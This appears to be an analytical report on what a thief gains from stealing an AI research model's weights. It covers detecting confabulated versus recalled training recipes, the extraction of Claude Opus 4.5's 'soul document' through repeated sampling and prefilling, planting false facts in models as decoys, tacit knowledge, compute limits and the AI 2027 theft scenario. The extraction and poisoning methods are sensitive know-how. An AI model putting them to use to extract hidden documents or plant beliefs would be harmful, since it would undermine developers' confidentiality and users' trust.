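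Refusals don't fully protect secrets, even from people who can only query the model. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's harmless answers can reveal something about a secret in its prompt even when it correctly refuses to disclose it. The most sensitive notes would be safer in a database that supplies text only to trusted users' prompts. The developer would also have to treat any employee who can fine-tune the model or copy its weights as a possible thief, because that employee could undo the confidentiality training just as an outsider could.

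## How could a thief tell a recalled recipe from an invented one?

Suppose a thief asks a stolen research model how much old web text to keep in a maths-heavy mix, and gets the answer, "About 12%. Below that, ordinary prose gets worse." A model that was never trained on the developer's notes could give much the same answer, with 10% instead of 12%, because its training data included many papers about training, and those are enough to produce a sensible figure. An invented recipe from a good model will often be roughly right, so the thief can't reject it for being absurd.

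### Why models make up details

A fluent, specific answer that a model has made up is called a confabulation, or more often a hallucination. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace part of the problem to pretraining. Generating a true statement is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is true, and they turn this into a bound:

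generation error rate ≥ 2 × (judging error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. When facts follow no pattern, the bound implies that a base model's error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least 20% of all the birthdays.

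Many entries in an experiment log also appear only once. But a data percentage is less arbitrary than a birthday, because a model that understands training could narrow it to between 5% and 20%. Its guesses would be closer to the truth than guessed birthdays, and harder to recognise as guesses.

Post-training often fails to stop models from guessing, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also attributes the problem to human raters' preference for answers that agree with them. A thief who asks "was it about 15%?" may get a yes for that reason alone.

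Current models still guess, some much more than others. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests specialist knowledge, subtracting wrong answers from right ones without penalising a model for declining to answer. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it answers about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it doesn't get right. But these questions have published answers, and a thief who fine-tunes a model to stop refusing requests might also make it guess more often.

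### The document recovered from Claude Opus 4.5

The best-known case of this problem with a real model began in November 2025, when Richard Weiss tried to extract Claude Opus 4.5's system message (the instructions that a company places before each conversation) on the day Anthropic released the model. In several attempts, the output included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss suspected that the model had made it up, because earlier Claude models had invented sections in the same situation. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes him as saying that he regenerated the answer ten times and found no difference except one missing remark in brackets.

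Weiss then used prefilling, giving the model the start of a text as if it had written it and letting it continue. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* adds that he ran several copies of the model and combined their output. He ended up with about 14,000 tokens describing the values and priorities Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, partly by supervised learning. She added that extractions were not always completely accurate, though most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document".

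Agreement between samples was good evidence before she said this, because the text was so long. Suppose a passage has 200 places where a writer could sensibly continue in more than one way, and two inventions happen to agree at each place 80% of the time. The chance that they agree everywhere is

0.8²⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁰

If two recalled copies agree at each place 99.9% of the time, the chance that they agree at all 200 places is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. This reasoning holds only if the model chooses its tokens partly at random, because a model that always picks the most probable token would also repeat an invention word for word.

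Regenerating an answer from the same starting point has another weakness, since the opening may push the model towards the same invention each time. In forum comments, Weiss reported that some sections came out word for word the same from different starting contexts, including in a version that another person had extracted. He also had the model continue past the end of the document 20 times, for five tokens each, and found no agreement between the continuations. This control showed that the model did not simply repeat itself whatever it was writing. Agreement was also weak in part of the document's first sentence, which the model seemed to have stored less firmly.

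Even so, Weiss wrote that he could not rule out "consistent hallucination". Training might leave a model with a false memory that it repeats as consistently as a true one. Agreement between repeated outputs can therefore show that a text is stored in the weights, but not that anyone at the developer wrote it. Askell confirmed that someone had in Weiss's case, but a thief can't expect the developer's confirmation.

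In January 2026 Anthropic published a version of the document, now called a constitution, that has more than 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Weiss extracted his text before then, so the model can't have copied it from the published version, and passages that match are strong evidence of recall. Passages that don't match are harder to interpret. The Decoder quotes the extracted text as calling Claude "core to the source of almost all of Anthropic's revenue". Some readers who compared the two texts suspect that the model made up its references to revenue, but Anthropic, which calls the constitution a "living document", might equally have removed them during revision. Outsiders would need the version used in training to count the model's errors.

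This document was also unusually easy to recover. Anthropic says it uses the constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude generates training data to help it learn the text. If the company treated the earlier document similarly, the model was trained on its contents in many forms, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that such variety makes a fact easy to retrieve. A developer would have little reason to do this for a single experiment note. A few wrong words also matter less in a description of values than in a recipe, which one wrong digit can spoil.

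Weiss did all this without the weights. A thief who had them could read the probability of every possible next token without sampling. Nearly all the probability should fall on one token at each step of a well-memorised passage, and it should spread across more tokens past the end of the document.

### When agreement misleads

Agreement between samples is much weaker evidence of recall for a single setting than for a document of 14,000 tokens. If a model that has never seen the notes gives "10%" a probability of 0.95 because it is the obvious round number, ten samples will all be "10%" about 60% of the time.

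Researchers usually compare samples by meaning, so that "12%" and "0.12" count as the same answer. A common measure is semantic entropy. It sorts the samples into groups with the same meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the share of samples in each group. If all ten samples mean 12%, H is zero. If eight mean 12% and two mean 15%, H is about 0.72. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

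Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree works well when its errors vary and badly when they don't. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave four models questions on science and general knowledge. For each wrong answer, they took 15 random samples as well as the model's most probable answer, and called the error self-consistent if every answer had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, detected errors that varied with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing. On self-consistent errors, it scored only between 0.36 and 0.54. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The errors of a large stolen model may therefore be the kind that checking for agreement cannot catch.

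Models also repeat themselves when there is no fact to recall. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had models answer open-ended prompts 50 times each and compared the answers by embedding similarity. In 79% of cases, a model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this threshold is too low because 20% to 32% of answers with different ideas also pass it. But answers in the original study passed two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 for answers from the same model, compared with 0.657 for human answers to the same prompts.

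When Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 models write metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. Models can agree on such a common answer without recalling a secret document. Likewise, if ten samples from a stolen model all recommend keeping some old web text and lowering the learning rate, the thief has probably found generic advice about data mixing. Word-for-word agreement on something unusual, as in the Claude case, is far better evidence of recall.

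The thief can also ask a model from another developer the same question. If a good public model also gives 12%, the figure may just be a popular guess. If only the stolen model gives it, recall becomes more likely, though the answer could still be an error specific to that model. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one Qwen model's self-consistent errors also appeared consistently in a larger Llama model. They also trained a detector that combined the first model's activations with those of a second model reading the same answer. For one Llama model on science questions, adding the second model raised the detector's score on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The gain would probably be smaller for a developer's secrets, since no second model could contain the right answer.

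### Signals inside the model

Activations may show whether a model has met something before, even when its answer doesn't. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four small Polish models about famous, obscure and invented people and places, and measured how concentrated the activity was in a few neurons before the models began to answer. One such measure is the inverse participation ratio, which is usually defined as

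IPR = Σ aᵢ⁴ / (Σ aᵢ²)²

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i. It equals 1 if a single neuron does everything and 1/n if n neurons contribute equally. The better of the two measures tested separated famous names from invented ones with a score of 0.95 to 1.00.

But a model can recognise a name without knowing the facts about it. The largest model got everything right in all five attempts for only 19 of 42 famous athletes. The measures that worked well for detecting familiar names were unreliable for telling right answers about those athletes from wrong ones. The models' answers also rarely expressed doubt. Of 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about people who don't exist, only two were refusals and one was hedged.

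A thief could use the stolen model's activations to check internal names. If the model mentions a setting called `judge_mix_after`, the thief could compare its activations on that name with those on made-up alternatives such as `score_mix_after`. A clear difference would suggest that `judge_mix_after` was in the training data, but it would not show that the value the model gives for the setting, 40 billion tokens, is correct.

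Familiarity might not even mean that the model was trained on the particular item. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tested an internal signal in image models and found that the signal could not distinguish training images from new images of the same kind. By analogy, a research model might show strong familiarity with a data-mixing note that it was never trained on, because it was trained on many similar notes.

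Some detectors look for invented details directly. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a probe that reads the activations h at each token and estimates the chance that the token belongs to an invented name, date or citation:

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are learned and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. On long answers from a Llama model with 70 billion weights, this simple probe scored 0.87, and a version with an added adapter scored 0.90. Semantic entropy scored 0.71.

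The probe learns from examples labelled true or invented. Obeso and colleagues got their labels from a Claude model that searched the web, but a thief can't look up private settings there. The thief would have to train the probe on public facts and hope it worked on private settings too. It might, since the probe also detected wrong answers in mathematics without any training on them.

A model may also recognise a fact that it can't produce when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports this for reversed questions when they are multiple choice. A thief could offer 5%, 8%, 12%, 15% and 25% in a shuffled order and see which one the stolen model picks. Ordinary good judgement could also lead a model to the recipe's value, so the thief should put the same question to a model that has never seen the notes.

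### Comparison with the base model and the file

The best model for that comparison is the stolen model's own base model, if the thief has it. Suppose the two give these probabilities for the share of old web text:

| Answer | Base model | Stolen model | Stolen ÷ base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 12% | 0.06 | 0.60 | 10 |
| 15% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.4 |

A general improvement in judgement might have raised the probabilities of a range of sensible values. A tenfold rise in the probability of one unusual number, while those of its neighbours fall, looks more like the effect of a particular document. Brzozowski and colleagues use the same comparison, but all the facts in their test were false. The comparison detects what training added, whether or not it is true.

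Other checks can expose an invented recipe but do little to confirm a genuine one. If the recipe lists Muon as the optimizer but the singular values of the weights look like those AdamW produces, that detail is wrong or concerns another model. A recipe with 100 billion training tokens, batches of 4 million tokens and 40,000 steps can't be right, because those steps would use 160 billion tokens. But a capable model can easily produce consistent figures, and the optimizer is easy to guess.

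### Testing a recipe by experiment

If the thief has enough compute for some training, small runs can test the recipe. The thief trains one small model with 12% old web text, as the recipe specifies, and others with 5% and 25%, then compares how well they do maths and write prose.

A recipe that works is only moderate evidence that the model recalled it, because a sensible invented recipe may also work. If a stolen model gives advice that most experts would reject, and the advice works, that is much stronger evidence of recall than if ordinary advice had worked. The invented note's warnings are useful in the same way, because they predict particular failures at 5% and 25%.

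Small runs can also make a genuine recipe look wrong. According to the note, every mix looks bad before 40 billion tokens, so a thief who stopped at 10 billion would probably conclude that the recipe was invented. Some techniques help only at large scale, and some settings that suit a large model are wrong for a small one.

A thief can combine several checks with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if genuine / chance of the result if invented)

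The following numbers are made up for illustration. The thief initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the recipe is genuine, which is odds of 1 to 4.

| Evidence | Chance if genuine | Chance if invented | Ratio | Chance that the recipe is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 20% |
| Samples agree | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| Small run succeeds | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 88% |

If the small run had failed, the chance would have dropped from 67% to 43%, so the thief would still have had some reason to try a larger run.

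The result depends heavily on how often invented recipes pass the checks. If an invented recipe had a 40% chance of producing agreement, which seems possible for a short, conventional one, the two checks would raise the thief's confidence that the recipe was recalled to only 64%. The checks also aren't independent, because a model that invents by choosing the standard option will choose it every time, and standard options usually work. If half of the invented recipes that produce agreement also succeed in a small run, success raises the thief's confidence from 67% to only 74%. Conversely, a genuine note that the model saw only once might not produce agreement at all.

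The thief may not care whether a recipe was recalled or invented, since an invented one that improves training is still useful. But an invented recipe might have come from any strong general model, so it would not show that the theft had yielded the developer's know-how. Origin matters most for the parts that would take too much compute to test. If the thief has good reason to think that the whole recipe was recalled, a few small experiments can justify trusting its advice about a very large run. Otherwise the thief must test each part, and so repeat many of the experiments that the recipe was supposed to make unnecessary.

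### Planted recipes

A false recipe might come from the developer, who could plant altered settings to trace leaks, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, or train false settings into a model to mislead anyone who stole it. There seems to be no public sign that any AI developer has done the latter, but related experiments suggest that it could work.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught false facts to a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as textbooks and news articles, and mixed them with the same number of ordinary web pages. The model then used the false facts in practical tasks. For example, after learning that cakes bake at 450°F, it could apply that temperature when writing code for a smart oven.

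The model's belief in the false facts fell only slightly when the researchers told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. It also kept believing most of them after debating a second model that pointed out contradictions. The model's internal representations of false and true facts were often similar. The main exceptions were false facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

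A planted figure of 15% for old web text contradicts nothing the model has learned, so it should be one of the easier falsehoods to teach. It would probably do better on the agreement and familiarity checks than a genuine note that appeared once, and comparison with the base model would also favour it. Suppose the thief in the worked example started with a 20% chance that the recipe was genuine, 20% that it was planted and 60% that the model had invented it. If planted recipes produce agreement 90% of the time, seeing agreement would change those chances to 40%, 45% and 15% respectively.

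Testing a recipe in a small run gives the thief a better chance of detecting a planted one. If a planted recipe has only a 10% chance of succeeding, success would raise the chance that the recipe was genuine from 40% to 79%. The developer could respond by planting a recipe that works in small runs but fails in large ones, if it knew of one. The thief might also become suspicious if the model recalled one setting far more reliably than everything around it.

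Decoys would also cause problems for the developer, whose own researchers use the model. A model that writes the false temperature into oven code would presumably write the false percentage into their configuration files. The developer could limit decoys to imaginary projects, but every employee who used the model would need a list of those projects to know what to ignore, and a spy could steal the list too.

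## Is the model a portable copy of the lab's research capacity?

A stolen research model might give a thief what they wanted without recalling any facts about its developer. Suppose the model can't reproduce anything from the invented note about old web text. When the thief asks it to improve a maths-heavy training run, it tries several shares of old text, judging each mix only after 40 billion tokens. It finds that ordinary prose gets worse at 5% and settles on a share near 12%. The thief now has the developer's result, along with a researcher that can work on the next one. On this view, a model's know-how lies in what it can do, so copying the file gives the thief the developer's whole research capacity at once.

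A stolen research model would supply only some of what AI research requires. In the example, the model had to run several experiments of 40 billion tokens each, which required processors, text to train on, software to launch the runs and measure the results, and someone to decide that mathematics was worth improving. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a similar list for a country that wants a nuclear weapon. Besides enriched uranium or plutonium, the country needs physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, money, institutions that can manage large construction projects, and somewhere to test the device.

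### The laser that nobody could build from papers

The best-known evidence that research skill is hard to pass on is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study of how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced this gas laser in 1970. It worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much above half of that. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and at the North American laboratories they had learned from. The device was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. But Collins found nobody who had built one from written sources alone, even with access to internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one.

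Secrecy was part of the reason. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that the work was done, but never enough for others to repeat it. Some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask would miss important details. A thief questioning a stolen model could miss details for the same reason.

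Other details were missing because the people who had built the lasers didn't know they mattered. Collins describes one in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. People who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. People working from a circuit diagram, which was correct but didn't give the length of the connecting lead, naturally put the capacitor on the bench. This made the lead too long, so its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) was too high and the laser would not work.

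Laser builders also sometimes took trouble over details that did not matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. But a third laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

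In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) extended the argument to nuclear weapons. They concluded that if design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, because building them again would partly mean reinventing them. In an article for The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

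Missing know-how can cause long delays, as these cases show, but it doesn't necessarily stop a capable rival. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser. Collins also warned that his example probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and few of the scientists had learned the craft as students.

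### What a model could learn from research records

A thief is less likely to be held back by unrecorded details when training a model than when building a laser. Nobody wrote down the length of the laser's lead, but the records of a training run usually include its settings, even those whose importance nobody has noticed. A model trained on thousands of such records might learn that a setting matters before the developer's researchers do.

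A model might also absorb skills that nobody has put into words. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that people have not formulated explicitly, and perhaps cannot, and which "therefore" can't be stored or transferred effectively by impersonal means such as computer files. That inference was reasonable in 1995, when someone had to formulate a skill before a computer could hold it, but training can put a skill into a file without anyone formulating it. Language models follow grammar rules that no one has fully written down, and models can act on rules they can't state. If models learn research judgement the same way, a thief could copy some tacit knowledge as easily as any other file.

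But some research work leaves no record. When a senior researcher looks at a bad loss curve and decides to wait another day, the log shows that the run continued, but not what she saw in the curve or that she had watched a similar run recover two years earlier. Engineers may know that one group of processors tends to produce faulty runs, and avoid it without telling anyone. A developer that trained its model on recordings of meetings and screens would capture more of this, though probably not all of it.

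How the model learned may matter as much as what was in the records. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn laser-building from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser. Every laboratory that successfully taught another had a working laser. A model that has only read research notes resembles the person with all the particulars, while one that has planned and run thousands of experiments and received scores for the results is more like someone who has built a laser. Two research models trained on the same documents could therefore be worth very different amounts to a thief.

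Stealing a practised model would be closer to hiring a researcher than to stealing papers. Of the twelve transfers of laser-building knowledge that Collins traced, four involved someone moving to another laboratory for a time. One British group built what it thought was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't find out why the copy failed, and gave up. A thief whose run fails can't telephone the developer, but can show the model the logs and ask what to try next. A good enough research model would give the thief some help, even if the thief's equipment was new to it.

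### Whether written instructions are enough

If written instructions were enough for an AI agent to reproduce a result, the thief would have less need for tacit knowledge. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) tested whether they are enough, using the records of a public competition to train a small GPT-2 model as quickly as possible. Each of its 19 tasks gave an agent the training script behind one record and asked it to match the next, faster one. The agent worked either without help or with a hint about what had changed. The hints came in three formats, from pseudocode (an outline of a program in ordinary words) to a description like a research paper's.

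The natural way to score such a task is by the share of the improvement that the agent recovers:

share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record)

If the old script took 10 minutes, the new record was 8 and the agent's version took 9, the agent has recovered half of the speedup. An agent that breaks the script recovers none of it, even if it understood the idea.

Zhao and colleagues found that the reasoning models of mid-2025 struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints. The models had working code to start from, a correct description of the change, and a task that ran quickly enough for them to test their work. A thief with a recipe from a stolen model might have none of these. The changes ranged from new algorithms to adjustments for particular hardware, which may not help a thief with different processors.

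Models have improved a great deal since then. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks. Turning a correct description into working code is therefore probably a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2025.

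Repeating the 2025 test with today's models would be inconclusive because the competition's records are public. A newer model may have the faster scripts in its training data and could recall the answer instead of working from the hint. A better test would use unpublished improvements.

### What current models can do alone

The stolen model would also have to choose what to work on, and current models are worse at this than at coding. METR included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program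 can check the answer, and the choice of a research direction may take months to prove right or wrong.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and graphic design. The tasks, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), require a model to gather context, use tools and cope with the complications that employees face. In October's results, the best models scored 65% on average against the standard Epoch expects of people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 82% by November, but that none of six models met the full standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also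 preferred their own output to better work by people.

These weaknesses would be serious in a model working without the developer's staff. A model that relies on its first attempt may choose a poor data mix and defend it. A model that reuses existing ideas could still be very useful to a thief if those ideas came from the developer's private records, because they would be new to the thief. But once the thief had tried them all, the model might have little to add.

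OpenAI's own figures show that its systems' research ability is uneven. The company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. According to later company figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

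A success rate of 46% sounds like half a researcher, but the thief has to find out which half of the work is right. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google. He compares this with an estimate of 26.7 hours based on METR's benchmark, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That implies

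- OpenAI: 26.7 hours / 133 ≈ 12 minutes
- Google: 26.7 hours / 177 ≈ 9 minutes

The same agents finish nearly half of the tasks lasting several hours but fail about one in five of those lasting a few minutes. Some of these failures may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, a thief who left such a model to run a long research project alone could expect many small errors and would need skilled people to catch them.

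A stolen internal model may do better than these figures suggest, because developers have stronger models than the ones outsiders test. The developer would also have trained this one for research, and it would be working on the kind of problem it knew best. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that in 2027 AI will reach a stage at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A model at that stage would make the strong claim nearly true of the lab's research staff, but the thief would still need resources for them to work with.

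### Compute for experiments

People who study AI progress disagree about how well extra research labour can substitute for computing power. If it substitutes well, a thief could run many copies of the stolen model and use them to plan fewer experiments more carefully. Otherwise, the copies would sit idle most of the time until experiments finished.

Two simple formulas show how much depends on this. Let L be research labour and K the computing power available for experiments, both set to 1 for a developer before it had research models. The speed of research could be

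√(L × K), if labour substitutes for compute fairly well, or

2 / (1/L + 1/K), if it substitutes badly.

Suppose the research model multiplies labour by 100, and the thief has a tenth of the developer's compute.

| | Labour | Compute | Speed if labour substitutes well | Speed if it substitutes badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer before the model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Developer with the model | 100 | 1 | 10 | 1.98 |
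| Thief without the model | 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Thief with the model | 100 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.20 |

Under the first formula, the theft makes the thief ten times as fast as before, and three times as fast as the developer used to be. Under the second, it hardly helps. The figures are only illustrative, and they overstate the thief's gain because running the copies also uses computing power. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford estimates that AI companies run their models on roughly 10,000 times the compute that outside users have. The estimate is loose, but it means that the same weights can do far more research inside the company than outside it.

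The best evidence on how much AI labour speeds up research comes from Anthropic. METR had unusual access to the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. This shows that extra labour helps a company that already has a great deal of compute, but the estimates can't be used to tell which formula is more accurate, because outsiders don't know how much useful labour the models added. With compute held fixed, a speed of 1.7 requires 2.9 times as much labour under the first formula and 5.7 times as much under the second.

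In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. Anthropic's redactions took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company describes them as covering confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that some facts about its research would help competitors who have their own staff, models and computers. That is a reason to think a recalled recipe has value apart from the model's skill, though a company may redact more than it needs to.

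Computing power also limits which discoveries are useful. Gundlach and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much less compute newer methods need to reach a given result, and finds that the savings depend heavily on model size. Developers at the largest scale have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers have gained much less, roughly as much as they gained from better hardware. Two changes that helped large models more were the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, and a revised rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text.

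*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates a model's capability C to its training compute F by a straight line:

C = k·log F + b

An innovation that raises b adds the same amount of capability at every scale, while one that raises k adds more as F grows. For example, suppose F is measured in units of a small test run, logarithms are base 10, b is 0, and an innovation raises k from 2 to 3.

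| Compute used | Capability, old method | Capability, new method | Compute the old method needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 6 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 18 | 1,000,000,000 |

The innovation appears worthless in the small test run. It reduces the compute needed by a factor of ten in a run a hundred times that size, and by a factor of a thousand in a run a million times that size.

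An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had allowed for this kind of improvement and judged it negligible when fitted to the data then available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the newer evidence as conclusive. It contrasts the usual assumption, that capability is the product of algorithms A and training compute T, with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. A formula with this property is

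C = min(A, T)

If the thief has compute T = 10, stealing algorithms that raise A from 10 to 100 adds nothing until the thief gets more compute. In practice, compute is presumably a less strict limit.

The effect on a stolen model's value depends on the thief's resources. A small group would gain little from methods that help only in very large training runs. A state with a large cluster could use them, and might gain more from a recipe the model recalls than from the model's research skill. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limited compute makes such methods harder to discover as well as to use. Even an excellent researcher might never find them through small experiments, which would show no benefit. A state that could afford one very large run, but not the dozens of large trials behind the recipe, would have good reason to want the developer's recorded results.

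### How a stolen copy ages

A stolen copy gets no further training from the developer. The developer keeps running experiments, trains its next model on the results and gives its researchers that better model. The thief can train the copy further, but only on results from the thief's own experiments and whatever the developer publishes.

METR's figures suggest that a copy falls behind quickly. Kinniment and colleagues find that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so after t months the newest models should have a horizon

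2^(t/3.6)

times as long as the copy's. That is 1.8 times after three months, 3.2 times after six and 10 times after a year. The rate is better established than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

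A model with a time horizon ten times as long does not necessarily make research ten times as fast. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares research speed more directly, in a pilot that gave people eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. On this one task, a thief who had stolen the older model would be slower than a lab using the newer one by roughly that factor. Naam argues that models' abilities in real work at OpenAI improved much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's benchmark would predict. If he is right, a stolen copy would also fall behind more slowly at such work.

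The model's skill may also go out of date more slowly than the settings and code it recalls. For example, the ability to recognise when a run is likely to recover could stay useful for years.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about uninvention depends on designers retiring without passing on what they know. Model weights do not lose knowledge this way, because a thief can store the file for ten years and still have exactly the same model. Its research advice would be out of date, but it might still be useful to a thief who was several years behind the developer.

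A thief with lasting access to the developer's servers could also take each new version, and would then be behind the developer by no more than the time between thefts. A single theft is most useful to someone who already has a large cluster ready to run the model's experiments.

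## What do forecasts and scenarios say about stolen research agents?

The most detailed account of a stolen research model is *AI 2027*, a work of fiction published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and four co-writers. It presents their best guess at how AI might develop, month by month, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, leads the field and a Chinese company, DeepCent, follows. China then steals the weights of OpenBrain's research model in February 2027.

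### What China gains from the theft

Kokotajlo and his co-writers rate each research model by a multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, a developer makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI. They attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and the research model speeds up only the algorithms. Overall progress is therefore roughly

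(multiplier + 1) / 2

times as fast as before. That is 1.25 for a multiplier of 1.5, and 2 for a multiplier of 3.

In the scenario, OpenBrain's Agent-1 has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, and China could speed up its research by nearly 50% by stealing it. That estimate seems to assume that China's own models hardly help. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, puts the multiplier from DeepCent's own models at 1.15 by the end of 2025. Switching to Agent-1 would then make DeepCent's research 1.5 / 1.15 ≈ 1.3 times as fast, a gain of about 30%.

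In AI 2027, China's leaders expect to get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, so they wait for a better model. Meanwhile their spies keep stealing algorithmic secrets, which are easier to get than weights and whose theft is harder for OpenBrain to detect. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which it retrains every day and which triples its algorithmic progress. This is the model that China steals.

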